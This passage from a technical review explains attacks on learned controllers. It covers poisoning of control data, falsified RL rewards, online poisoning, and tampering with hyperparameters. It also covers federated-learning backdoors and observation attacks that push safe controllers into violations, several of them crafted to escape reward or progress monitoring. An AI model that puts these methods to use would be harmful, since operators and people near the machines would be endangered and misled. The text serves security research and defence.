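With several state variables, an attacker might need to change even less. Digge and colleagues suggest shifting only the directions in which the controlled machine is closest to instability, but they leave this to future work.

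### Changes fitted to the design method

An attacker who knows how the designer computes the controller can look for the most damaging change of a given size. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, treat this as one optimisation problem inside another. In the inner problem, the designer finds the best controller for the altered data. In the outer problem, the attacker, who has no model of the machine, searches for the alteration that makes this controller perform worst on the original data. The search may stop at an alteration that is more damaging than similar ones, so it is not guaranteed to find the most damaging one overall.

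The attack was tested on a simulated flexible transmission, with 512 recorded data points. The designer's method chose the controller that came closest to a desired response. For an experiment with random inputs, the table gives the share of simulations in which the resulting system was unstable. The size of each change is given as a percentage of the recorded signal's overall size.

| Change to recorded inputs | Outputs changed by 1% | Outputs changed by 3.7% | Outputs changed by 5.7% |
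|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 34.4% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 0% | 54.7% | 88.9% |

These changes are moderate, but far smaller than the ones in Digge and colleagues' proof. Random noise as large as the 20 per cent change to the inputs hardly affected the controller's performance.

Changing only the outputs almost never caused instability, so Russo and Proutiere recommend strict checks on the recorded inputs. These checks are easy because the designer chose the inputs and can keep a separate copy. But they would not stop Digge and colleagues' attack, which doesn't alter the inputs.

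A second experiment drove the machine with a single pulse instead of random inputs. The share of unstable systems peaked at 47.1 per cent, when the attacker changed the inputs by 20 per cent and the outputs by only 1 per cent. Raising the change in the outputs to 5.7 per cent lowered the share to 1.6 per cent. The stronger attack could do less harm because the attacker was maximising the designer's error score rather than instability. An attacker who aimed directly at instability might make more systems unstable than in either experiment.

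Russo and Proutiere tried that with a related design method, on the same model of a chemical reactor that Digge and colleagues later used. Very small changes to the inputs made the system unstable. In preliminary tests, changing the outputs by no more than 0.001 also made it unstable, in an experiment where the inputs had a typical size of 1. They did not report how the method handled random errors that small, so it is hard to tell how much the attacker's careful choice of changes mattered.

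They also derive a limit on how far an attack can move the controller's parameters. The limit is lower when the record is more informative, which suggests that varied experiments offer some protection. But the random inputs led to the highest rates of instability, even though they are more informative than a pulse.

The proof of this limit also has a gap, because it assumes that an attack cannot make the record less informative. For example, suppose a controller has one parameter, equal to the recorded input divided by the recorded output. If both are 1, the parameter is 1. Halving the recorded output raises the parameter to 2, a change of 1, but the formula allows a change of only 0.5. The formula is therefore unreliable for deciding how much tampering a design can tolerate.

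### Falsified rewards

In reinforcement learning, an attacker can also alter the rewards. In *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, Huang and Zhu (2020) consider an attacker who always falsifies the reward for a given state and action in the same way, by at most ε. They study Q-learning, which estimates the total reward to expect after each action, with rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay, and then picks the action with the highest estimate. They prove that the estimates still converge, to within ε/(1−γ) of their correct values.

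The limit is the sum of the largest possible changes at each step: ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ). Huang and Zhu call the theorem "No Butterfly Effect" because a small change to the rewards can affect the estimates only proportionately.

A slight change can have a disproportionate effect on behaviour by reversing a close choice, as it did for the planner in *Off the Rails*. Huang and Zhu prove that for any two policies, there are two arbitrarily close sets of estimates, one leading to each policy.

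Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.95 and the delivery car from the previous section must either always keep its distance or always tailgate. Keeping its distance earns 1.000 per step, for a discounted total of 1.000/0.05 = 20. Tailgating earns 0.975 per step after a penalty, for a discounted total of 19.5, which is 0.5 less.

With ε = 0.02, the attacker can change each total by at most 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. That is less than the gap between the totals, but the attacker can lower the total for keeping distance and raise the one for tailgating. If the car receives a reward of 0.980 for keeping its distance and 0.995 for tailgating, the totals become 19.6 and 19.9, and the car learns to tailgate.

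The reversal depends on the two habits leading to separate sequences of states, so that the attacker can falsify every later reward differently for each habit. If both actions led to the same state after one step, only the rewards for that step could differ, and the attacker could close a gap of at most 0.04.

The car loses only 0.5 of its true reward by switching to tailgating. No attack of this size can make it lose more than 0.8, twice the limit on each estimate. This bound does little to ensure safety if the reward barely reflects it.

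The same sum applies to the safety cost. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the cost is a graded measure of how closely the car follows other vehicles, averaging 0.07 per step. The true total is 0.07/0.01 = 7, above the limit of 5. If the attacker understates the cost by 0.02 at every step, the learned total is 0.05/0.01 = 5, and the policy appears to meet its limit. A small change is enough because the policy is not far over the limit and the attacker alters every step.

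### Which policies an attacker can teach cheaply

An attacker may instead want the learner to adopt a particular policy and be willing to make large changes, as long as they are rare. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is possible in linear decision problems, where the rewards and the probabilities of the next state are weighted sums of fixed features of the state and action.

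They measure an attack by the sum of all its changes to the rewards. An attack is cheap if this sum grows more slowly than the number of training episodes, so that the average change per episode shrinks towards zero. To find out whether a cheap attack exists, they search for false reward weights that satisfy three conditions:

- In every state that the target policy visits, its action looks better than every alternative by some positive margin.
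- The rewards for the target policy's own actions stay the same.
- The weights stay within a fixed size.

If such weights exist, an attack that alters only a small share of the rewards works against any learner whose average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero as it trains. The attacker changes the reward only when the learner departs from the target policy, which happens less and less often as the learner comes to rate that policy as best.

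Suppose the delivery car chooses a slow, medium or fast speed for each trip, and its model assumes that reward rises or falls in a straight line with speed. The true rewards are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The attacker wants the car to learn to drive fast, so he reports 0.1 for slow and 0.3 for medium, and leaves fast at 0.5. If the car tries the slow speed 100 times in 10,000 trips and otherwise drives fast, the changes add up to 100 × 0.8 = 80, which is only 0.008 per trip, although each change covers most of the reward scale.

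The attacker cannot teach this car to prefer medium, because the middle value on a straight line is the average of the two ends and so can never be higher than both. When the three conditions have no solution, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that a standard learning program resists attack, in the sense that any successful attack requires a total amount of tampering proportional to the number of episodes.

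This resistance applies to only one target policy, preferring medium speed, and the car can still learn to drive fast. The proof also requires only one learner that resists, so small changes to the data might be enough to mislead a different one. The resistance depends on the car's model as much as on its task. If the car kept a separate estimate for each speed, the attacker could report 0.1 for both slow and fast and make medium look best.

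Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the theory on less idealized problems by training neural networks to build approximate linear versions of three simulated tasks. In one task, the attacker tried to make a two-legged running robot go backwards. They collected 100 vulnerable and 100 resistant versions and trained for up to 20,000 episodes.

| Task | Attack succeeded where the theory predicted success | Attack failed where the theory predicted failure |
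|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (running robot) | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain-Car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The predictions were good, but the attack still reached its goal in 7 to 12 per cent of the cases predicted to resist it. Because training is partly random, some networks trained for the same task were vulnerable and others were resistant. An engineer would therefore have to repeat the check after every retraining.

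The main theorem assumes that the attacker knows the features, the rewards and how the environment behaves. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also describe an attack in which the attacker estimates the necessary information while the victim trains. Under further assumptions, the total amount of tampering after T episodes grows roughly like T^(3/4), so the average per episode still shrinks as training continues.

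### Poisoning a system while it learns

An attacker who can watch an online learner can choose each change to the data based on the effects of earlier changes. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) treats this as a control problem, with the learner's current model as the state and the altered data as the control input. The attacker knows the learner's update rule and the data so far, but not future data. At each step, the attacker's objective penalizes both the size of the change and the distance between the current model and the one the attacker wants.

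In one version of the attack, the attacker uses past data to simulate what may arrive next. The attacker plans a series of changes, makes only the first, then plans again from the new situation. Engineers use the same method, called model predictive control, to run chemical plants and vehicles.

The first test used a program that learns the centres of two clusters of numbers. The true centres were −1 and 1, the program's initial estimates were −2 and 2, and the attacker wanted it to learn −3 and 3. The table gives the attacker's total cost over 500 steps, with later steps counting for less.

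| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Considers only the current step | 3,372 |
| Plans 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Knows all future data | 1,256 |

The planner first made large changes, which quickly moved the centres towards the target, and then smaller ones to hold them there. The attacker who considered only the current step made small changes throughout and failed. The program's learning rate was 0.01, so one altered number barely moved its model. Most of the benefit of a large change comes in later steps, which this attacker ignored.

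On ten real datasets, an attacker who planned far enough ahead again did almost as well as one with perfect foresight, while the short-sighted attack did only slightly better than no attack. The early burst of large changes also gives a defender the best chance to notice the attack.

If a filter rejects large changes, an attacker may achieve very little against a learner that simply averages. For the car that estimates its braking distance, altering each measurement by at most half a metre shifts the estimate by at most half a metre, however long the attack lasts. This assumes that the attacker does not change the learning rate, because raising it can make the updates unstable. The shift matters only if the car leaves a margin of less than half a metre.

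These tests attacked programs that sort or group data, not controllers, and the theory assumes that the learner does not influence the data it receives next. A controller does influence that data, which can help an attacker. For example, the car that avoids a road after false measurements stops collecting the data that would correct what it learned.

### Data that reveal nothing about the machine

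A designer who knew that an attacker had used δ = 2 could subtract the shift and recover the true machine. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Lu, Lai and Xu (2025) consider a victim who knows the method of attack. They use rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, to design an attack that makes the training data carry as little information as possible about how the real environment behaves.

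Suppose the delivery car is equally likely, before training, to have strong or weak brakes. The attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to supply data for strong brakes or weak ones, regardless of which the car has. Even a victim who knows the attacker does this learns nothing from the data about the brakes, and must still treat the two cases as equally likely. A policy suited to strong brakes may be dangerous if the brakes are weak, while one suited to weak brakes wastes time if they are strong.

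Lu and colleagues prove that the victim's expected loss of reward is at least m × Pₑ, where m is the smallest loss from any wrong policy and Pₑ is the probability that even the best guess about the real environment is wrong. For the brakes, Pₑ is one half, so the expected loss is at least m/2. When there are many possible environments, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on Pₑ. This bound can be weak. For the brakes, it is only about 0.23.

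In a simulated example with three states and two equally likely environments, a victim who knew the attacker's method and chose the best policy for that situation still lost 44.3 per cent of the achievable reward. A victim who trusted the data could do worse, for example by driving as if weak brakes were strong.

The attack described by Lu and colleagues defeats the victim because different environments lead to the same data. They present the attacker's random choice as central, but an attacker who always supplies the data for strong brakes reveals just as little. In their example, falsifying one environment takes 1.5 units of effort and falsifying the other takes 2. Always showing the second environment's data takes 0.75 units on average, compared with 0.875 for choosing by a fair coin.

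This attack requires large changes. The attacker replaces the apparent behaviour of the whole environment or relabels every state in the record. In one test, the learner had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the attacker could shift each of its four sensor readings by 0.3 throughout a training run. For the pole's angle, 0.3 radians is about 17 degrees, and the task counts the pole as fallen at 12 degrees.

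The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. The victim starts with a fixed list of possible environments and their probabilities, and each environment has its own best policy. The real environment stays the same in training and in use. Most importantly, the victim receives no clean data during training or afterwards. A car that accurately measured its stopping distance on one drive would learn which brakes it had. If its makers already knew that the brakes were almost certainly strong, the attacker would have little uncertainty to exploit.

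## Training experiments on changed hyperparameters

An intruder who can edit a system's training settings can change what it learns without tampering with its data or rewards. A small edit to the learning rate, the discount factor or the clip range, for example, can be enough.

### Learning rate

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how the network's error would change if it adjusted each weight slightly, then moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the error. The learning rate, η (eta), sets the length of the step.

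Suppose a program has a single weight, and the slope of its error grows by 10 for every unit of distance between that weight and its best value. At distance d the slope is 10d, so a training step with learning rate η moves the weight by 10ηd towards the best value. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by 1 − 10η.

With η = 0.19, the factor is −0.9. The weight overshoots at every step, but by less each time, and after 50 steps the distance is about 0.5% of its starting value. With η = 0.21, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the distance is 117 times its starting value.

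An intruder who can't change the settings may be able to achieve the same result by altering the data. Suppose the program predicts a value by multiplying the weight by a sensor reading x, and its error is half the squared difference from the correct value. The steepness is then x², because a change in the weight is multiplied by x in the prediction and by x again in the slope. A reading of 3.16 gives a steepness of 10. Enlarging the reading by 6 per cent raises the steepness to 11.24, and with η = 0.19 the factor becomes −1.13. Any enlargement above about 2.6 per cent makes the weight diverge.

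Many training programs cap the slope they use, which prevents this runaway growth. With a cap of 10 and η = 0.21, the weight in the example stops diverging but keeps swinging about one unit to either side of the best value. That may be worse for security, because engineers are more likely to notice a training run that collapses than one that ends with a mediocre policy.

### Discount factor

Suppose a car makes 20 decisions a second, and an action earns it 10 points now but leads to a crash 50 steps (2.5 seconds) later, with a penalty of 100. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the penalty counts for 100 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60, so the car learns to avoid the action. With γ = 0.95, the penalty counts for about 8, so the car learns to take the 10 points. The preference switches at a γ of about 0.955.

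Lowering γ can also loosen a safety limit that nobody has edited, because γ discounts the safety cost as well as the reward. The delivery car's limit is 5. With γ = 0.99, constant tailgating has a discounted cost of 100, so the car can tailgate 5 per cent of the time and still meet the limit. With γ = 0.95, constant tailgating has a discounted cost of only 20, so the car can tailgate 25 per cent of the time. An engineer who checked the limit would still see 5. To catch the change, they would have to measure the trained car's cost with the original γ or count the steps it spent too close.

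### Clipping

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method, uses clipping to limit how far one batch of experience moves the policy. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, use the standard formula in a system that keeps training a language model while people use it. For each action in the batch, the program tries to maximise

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A).

Here ρ (rho) is the action's new probability divided by its old one, A is how much better the action turned out than expected, and c is the clip range. If ρ is outside the range from 1 − c to 1 + c, the clip function replaces it with the nearer end of that range.

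Suppose the policy chose an action with probability 0.10 and the action turned out well. With a clip range of c = 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise the probability above 0.12 in one batch, but doesn't prevent a larger increase. If five batches in a row favour the action, its probability can rise to about 0.25, or to about 0.76 with c = 0.5. A wider clip range therefore lets a short run of poisoned data move the policy further.

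### Why an edit could go unnoticed

A tampered setting can look like a reasonable choice. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested discount factors (γ) of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 and learning rates from 0.00005 to 0.005, all as reasonable choices. They found that lower discount factors, combined with other changes, worked well for tasks with short runs, such as voltage control. If an intruder lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95 in a voltage controller, the change could appear to follow published advice.

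There may also be no record of the intended setting. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. Of these, 21 reported no hyperparameters, 24 reported some and 21 reported all. Companies may keep better records than researchers publish, but the papers alone would not be enough to check most of these systems for a changed value.

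The harm can also come long after the edit. A changed learning rate has no effect on a trained policy until somebody retrains it, and by the time the retrained policy fails on the road, the intruder may have restored the old value. In a system that keeps learning during operation, the edit takes effect immediately, but the system's behaviour may drift slowly enough to look like ordinary adaptation.

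All of this is an inference from how training works. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) treats "training-time attack" as another name for data poisoning, so its use of the term doesn't cover changes to settings. The malicious update in *Stable but Unsafe* changes settings, but not ones that govern learning. Most experiments on hyperparameters come from researchers looking for the values that work best. They changed the values openly and usually measured how well the policy did its task, so their results show how vulnerable training is to accidental bad choices, but not what a deliberate attacker could achieve or how often a policy would break a safety limit.

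### How much one setting can change

Li and colleagues trained teams of controllers on 18 simulated tasks, in which the teams moved objects with robot hands, flew groups of drones, managed traffic or regulated the voltage of a power grid. They changed one of 15 hyperparameters at a time, which gave 34 versions for each task, and trained each version with five random seeds. They then tested every policy without disturbances, under 13 kinds of disturbance, and after each disturbance had stopped, for a total of 82,620 experiments.

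In the most sensitive tasks, changing one setting moved ordinary performance by up to 190 per cent and robustness (performance under disturbance) by up to 1,123 per cent. These figures include both improvements and declines. They are percentages of the gap between the scores of an untrained policy and one trained with the default settings, and that gap can be small. For example, if an untrained policy scored 10 under attack and the default policy scored 12, a change of 22 points would count as 1,100 per cent.

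The result on early stopping seems more relevant to security. Robustness kept changing after ordinary performance had levelled off. Li and colleagues compared the last version of each policy with the version that had the best combined score for ordinary performance, robustness and recovery. Choosing the best version improved robustness by 13.6 per cent on average, but ordinary performance by only 2.9 per cent. They did not test an attack based on this, but an intruder who could change settings such as the length of training might be able to stop it at a point where a policy passes its ordinary tests but resists attacks badly.

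Some of the disturbances in these experiments were deliberate attacks, including white-box changes to observations, but the simulated attackers never changed the hyperparameters. An attacker's own hyperparameters also matter. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) typically trained 100 to 200 attackers with different hyperparameters and reported the result of the most damaging one. A policy that survives a single, badly tuned attacker may therefore be much weaker than it looks.

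In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies on fixed recordings, using ten algorithms and 114 datasets. Hyperparameter settings caused more variation than the random seed in 92 per cent of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83 per cent with outliers removed. Among the best quarter of settings, however, the variation was about the same as between seeds.

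Many settings give nearly the same task score, which is convenient for engineers but also lets an intruder change the settings with little effect on the score. Omi and colleagues measured only task performance, so it is unknown whether the policies trained with these settings differ in safety.

Most algorithms were sensitive mainly to one to three hyperparameters, but these often differed between tasks. In Atari games, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm tested. In tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot, the discount factor mattered most for one algorithm and the size of the network for another. An intruder would need to know which setting to change, and the published collection of policies, with their settings and scores, could help them find it. The collection could also help a defender decide which settings to watch.

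Even resetting hyperparameters to a software library's defaults can harm performance. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the performance of whoever produced the recordings, the defaults scored 0.47 in 25 test environments, while fully tuned settings scored 0.93. The reset would look like routine maintenance, but any ordinary performance test would reveal a loss this large, so an intruder who wanted to stay hidden would need a subtler change.

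McFadden and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with a program that defends a simulated network of 13 computers. They trained one version with default PPO settings and others with a single change to the learning rate, discount factor or clip range. They did 20 training runs for each version. After 2.5 million steps, the final scores differed drastically.

Their measure is closer to a safety cost than most, because the score contains only penalties. For example, the defender loses 10 points each time the intruder disrupts the critical server, and fewer points for every compromised computer. It also loses a point for restoring a computer, so the score still mixes penalties for harm with a penalty for preventing it.

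Longer training might have closed some of the gap, because the versions with a changed learning rate or discount factor were still improving when training ended. They also varied more from run to run. At 500,000 steps, the upper end of the range for the changed learning rate looked like the second-best result of the four, although its average was lower. An engineer who trained only one policy could have had a lucky run and concluded that the new learning rate was fine.

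### Settings that stop working later

Hyperparameters that work well on one task can fail on another. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Nolle, Cusack and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to park in four kinds of space, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. They tuned the hyperparameters on perpendicular spaces. The car reached a 100 per cent success rate in perpendicular and diagonal spaces, but it never learned to park parallel to the road.

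Parallel parking required an adjusted reward, but the original hyperparameters still failed with it, even though nobody had tampered with the system. The car also needed different learning rates, more stored experience, larger batches and longer training. If an online learner is this sensitive to a change of task, an intruder may only have to block or reverse a routine retuning to cause a similar failure.

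Nolle and colleagues reported how often the car parked successfully. An attempt could fail because the car crashed or because it ran out of time, and only a crash is a safety problem, so the success rate doesn't show how dangerous the wrong settings were.

Fallah and colleagues trained a model on stored conversations, reusing each one until it reached a maximum age, counted in updates to the model. With one training algorithm, raising the maximum age from 1 to 5 and then to 25 made the model better at resisting users who tried to make it break its rules. Raising it to 50 made training unstable, because the stored conversations came from versions of the model that were too different from the current one.

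An engineer who had seen each earlier increase help might well approve the next one. A different algorithm tolerated an age of 50, so a check that rejected unusual values would also have to account for which algorithm was running. The learner was a language model, so a physical controller may fail at a different value.

### Settings and backdoors in federated learning

The clearest evidence that settings affect a deliberate attack comes from federated learning, in which many computers, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the model to some of the clients, which train it on their own data and return their changes for the server to average. Malicious clients can use this process to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a wrong answer whenever its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a white rectangle in the corner of an image.

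*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) examines how the honest clients' settings affect such attacks. In a simplified version of the paper's analysis, honest and malicious clients push the model in opposite directions along equally steep slopes. If 10 per cent of the clients are malicious, the attackers prevail when their learning rate is more than nine times the honest one. Lowering the honest rate from 0.2 to 0.05 therefore lowers the rate the attackers must exceed from 1.8 to 0.45.

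Attackers can raise their own learning rate, but in some tests very high rates reduced the shared model to random guessing, which would be easy to notice. Lowering the honest participants' rate would help the attackers without that risk.

The main experiments used 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The attack began after 1,000 rounds of honest training and lasted 200 rounds. The table shows how many percentage points the attackers' best backdoor success rate fell when the honest clients raised one setting. Local epochs are the passes each client makes through its own data in a round, and momentum carries part of each step into the next.

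| Attack | Learning rate, 0.05 to 0.5 | Local epochs, 2 to 20 | Momentum, 0.8 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 4.3 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| Chameleon | 51.8 | 62.2 | 18.4 |
| DarkFed | 41.3 | 35.5 | 10.3 |
| FCBA | 32.3 | 27.3 | 26.8 |

Lachnit and Karame present these results as a defence, but an intruder could use them to weaken a model. An honest learning rate of 0.2 gave much better resistance to backdoors than 0.05, with about the same accuracy on ordinary images. An intruder who cut the rate from 0.2 to 0.05 would therefore make the model easier to attack, and a test on ordinary images would probably not reveal it.

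Something similar had already happened by accident in the original published tests of A3FL, where the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame held the rate constant at 0.02, the backdoor's success rate after the attack fell by about 42 per cent, and the time it kept working on more than half of the triggered images fell by up to 79 per cent. Holding the rate constant also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by up to 9.7 per cent.

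Good settings are far from a complete defence. Tuning several of the honest participants' settings together cut the success rate of the A3FL backdoor attack by at most 20.9 percentage points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.9 points. In a simple statistical model, five of these settings together explained only about a fifth of the variation in backdoor success. Attackers can also adjust their own settings in response.

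The experiments also assume that the server is honest. The server chooses and sends out the honest clients' settings, so an intruder who controlled it could lower all their learning rates with one edit. The intruder could also alter the shared model directly, but a new learning rate would look more like routine maintenance. Careless tampering would be easier to spot because it can make training fail. When Lachnit and Karame let each client pick its settings at random, training failed in four of six tests, with accuracy stuck below 25 per cent.

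## Simulated attacks on controllers trained to be safe

Few of the experiments on hyperparameters counted safety violations. Simulated attacks on trained controllers give more direct evidence, because the simulator can record every violation. In 2022, Liu and colleagues tested the two attacks from their proofs on simulated robots, and later studies followed their approach.

### Cars, drones and walking robots

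The experiments used a car, a drone and a four-legged robot called an ant, each trained on two tasks. In the running task, a robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundary lines and incurs a cost if it crosses a line or exceeds a speed limit. In the circling task, it earns reward for moving clockwise around a circle and incurs a cost if it leaves a safe zone that is smaller than the circle. In both tasks, a robot can earn more reward by breaking the safety rule. Each controller was trained with five random seeds, and every resulting policy was tested in 50 runs per attack.

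Without an attack, the running car averaged a reward of 561 and a safety cost of 0.16, far below the limit of 5. When the reward-maximising attacker changed each observed value by up to 0.05, the cost rose to 184 and the reward to 625. The car was probably speeding for most of each run, since reward in this task comes from speed and the cost hardly varied between runs.

The table shows the average safety cost in all six tasks. The attacker could change each value by up to 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the other robots.

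| Task | No attack | Attack that maximises change in action | Cost-maximising attack | Reward-maximising attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 0.2 | 3.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone, running | 0.0 | 1.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant, running | 1.3 | 2.5 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car, circling | 1.3 | 21.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone, circling | 4.6 | 29.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
| Ant, circling | 4.5 | 5.3 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

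The attack that maximises the change in action comes from earlier research on reward. It looks for the false observation that shifts the policy's action probabilities the most, whether or not the new action is dangerous. For a car just below the speed limit, the largest change might be hard braking, which lowers the reward but makes the car safer. In the car's circling task, the original version of this attack raised the safety cost less than random noise did.

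Liu and colleagues strengthened this attack by using it only when the robot was already at high risk, and the table shows results for the stronger version. The average cost still stayed below the limit of 5 in all three running tasks. Engineers who tested their controllers only with this attack would have passed three policies that the other two attacks made very unsafe.

The circling drone is an exception, because the change in action did the most harm there. The reward-maximising attack also lowered reward instead of raising it in two tasks, from 707 to 122 for the drone and from 447 to 296 for the circling car. An operator monitoring reward would probably have noticed the attack in both cases. In the other four tasks the reward rose, so that check would have missed the attack.

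Liu and colleagues also attacked controllers trained with three other safe reinforcement learning algorithms. These became unsafe under strong attacks too, so the weakness was not specific to one training method.

### Training on noise and training on attacks

Training on random noise did not lower the running car's cost under attack, which stayed at 184. Random changes mostly cancel out, so training on them rarely exposes a policy to the coordinated changes an attacker would choose.

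For the running drone, noise cut the cost under the cost-maximising attack from 79 to 0.04, but the cost was still 33 under the reward-maximising attack and rose from 1.8 to 31 under the attack on actions. A defence that looks almost perfect against one attack can therefore make another worse.

Liu and colleagues also tried a defence that had protected reward well. During training, it penalises the policy if a false observation would change its action probabilities. This lowered the running car's cost under attack from 184 to at most about 14, but raised the circling car's cost under the cost-maximising attack from 39 to 126. Two variants of this defence produced ants that hardly moved in the circling task. These ants had no safety cost but earned less than 1 point of reward, compared with 187 for the original controller.

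Adversarial training was much more effective. The robot practises while an attacker alters its observations. The training program updates the policy, then the critics that the attacker uses to find harmful changes. Liu and colleagues started with a small perturbation budget and increased it gradually, because a strong attacker can stop a policy from learning anything early in training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty and notes that weak attacks add little robustness.

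The next table shows the results of training against the reward-maximising attacker. The cost is the highest average under any of the three attacks.

| Task | Reward without attack, before | Reward without attack, after | Highest cost, before | Highest cost, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 561 | 498 | 184.1 | 0.04 |
| Drone, running | 346 | 226 | 79.0 | 6.6 |
| Ant, running | 703 | 596 | 120.7 | 1.6 |
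| Car, circling | 447 | 275 | 89.2 | 2.2 |
| Drone, circling | 707 | 358 | 29.0 | 6.8 |
| Ant, circling | 187 | 123 | 80.6 | 5.7 |

Adversarial training cut the cost by at least three quarters in every task, but three of the six controllers still exceeded the limit of 5. They also earned 11 to 49 per cent less reward when not under attack. Training the circling car against the cost-maximising attacker instead lowered its reward slightly more, from 447 to 270.

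Policies trained against the cost-maximising attacker met the limit under that attack in all six tasks, but exceeded it in five under the reward-maximising attack. The quick search for high-cost observations had therefore missed some of the worst ones.

Liu and colleagues trained and tested with the same perturbation budget, so their results don't show how the controllers would cope with a slightly larger change. They warn that the method is expensive for real machines and may be unstable in complex tasks. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) tested defences against its own attack and ranked them in nearly the opposite order. Adversarial training protected the controllers inconsistently, while the penalty on changed actions led to lower costs.

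### Attacking a written safety rule

Liu and colleagues' attacker uses a learned estimate of future cost. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2026) instead starts from a safety rule written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about how quantities change over time. For a small robot that has to reach a goal, the rule requires the robot to eventually come within a set distance of the goal and to always stay outside the hazards.

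Each requirement has a robustness value, which is positive if the robot meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. For "always", the value comes from the worst moment of the run. If a hazard has a radius of 0.2 metres and the robot never comes closer than 0.5 metres to its centre, the value is 0.3. For "eventually", the value comes from the best moment. If a goal has a radius of 0.3 metres and the robot never comes closer than 2 metres to its centre, the value is −1.7. The value of the whole formula is the lower of the two, −1.7.

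The formula helps explain why attackers who reduce the overall score often fail to cause accidents. The goal's number is the lower one until the robot reaches the goal, so an attacker can reduce the score by keeping the robot away from the goal without bringing it closer to a hazard.

Jiang and colleagues therefore attack only the safety requirement. At each step, the attacker picks a dangerous action, then searches within the perturbation budget for a false observation that makes the policy choose a similar action. The attacker also rejects any false observation that makes progress towards the goal look worse than it is, so a check on progress would not reveal the attack.

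The attacker's method depends on what they know. With a model of the machine, they can calculate which action would reduce the safety margin most at the next step. Without one, they train a second policy on the reversed rule, so that it learns to enter hazards. If they have no copy of the controller, they train a substitute. In every case, the attacker knows the safety formula and can change all the sensor readings.

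Jiang and colleagues ran each attack 500 times, on the robot, a car driving in a circle, an electric motor and a simple bicycle model. Without an attack, the controllers broke the safety rule in fewer than 2 per cent of runs. The table gives the share of runs with a violation when the attacker could change each value by up to 0.15. The last column gives the results for the best of three older attacks that target reward or actions.

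| Task | Knows policy and machine | Knows policy only | Knows machine only | Knows neither | Older attack, knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reaching a goal | 74.6% | 62.4% | 52.0% | 38.6% | 11.4% |
| Car in a circle | 90.4% | 32.6% | 26.8% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Electric motor | 46.0% | 41.2% | 24.4% | 22.4% | 21.2% |
| Bicycle | 46.2% | 38.6% | 35.6% | 28.8% | 23.0% |

The paper compares the new attack's 90.4 per cent for the car with less than 17 per cent for the older attacks. Most of that difference comes from what the attacker knew. The older attackers knew neither the policy nor the machine, and the new attack achieved only 19.2 per cent under the same conditions. The new attack has a much clearer advantage for the robot.

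Smaller changes caused fewer violations. With a budget of 0.01, an attacker with full knowledge caused violations in 5.6 per cent of the robot's runs and 18 to 23 per cent of runs in the other tasks.

A copy of the policy alone may be of limited use to an intruder. In the car's task, attacks using only the copy raised the violation rate from 19.2 to 32.6 per cent, while attacks that also used a model of the machine raised it to 90.4 per cent. Attacks that rely on substitutes may be much less effective, although *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites evidence that attacks made for one learning algorithm transfer strongly to others.

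They also attacked controllers trained with four other safe reinforcement learning algorithms and compared their new method with Liu and colleagues' attacks. When neither attacker had inside knowledge, Liu and colleagues' cost-maximising attack caused more violations in 31 of 32 comparisons. For one controller in the car's task, it caused violations in 54.3 per cent of runs, compared with 22 per cent for the new method. So attackers using the written rule aren't generally more effective than those using a learned estimate of cost, at least against controllers trained with a cost.

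The fully informed version of the new method considers only the next step, which is likely a weakness. It picks the action that looks worst immediately and may miss a milder one that leads to a crash later. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a similar two-stage attack on a simulated driving agent, but trains the attacker to cause unsafe actions over several steps.

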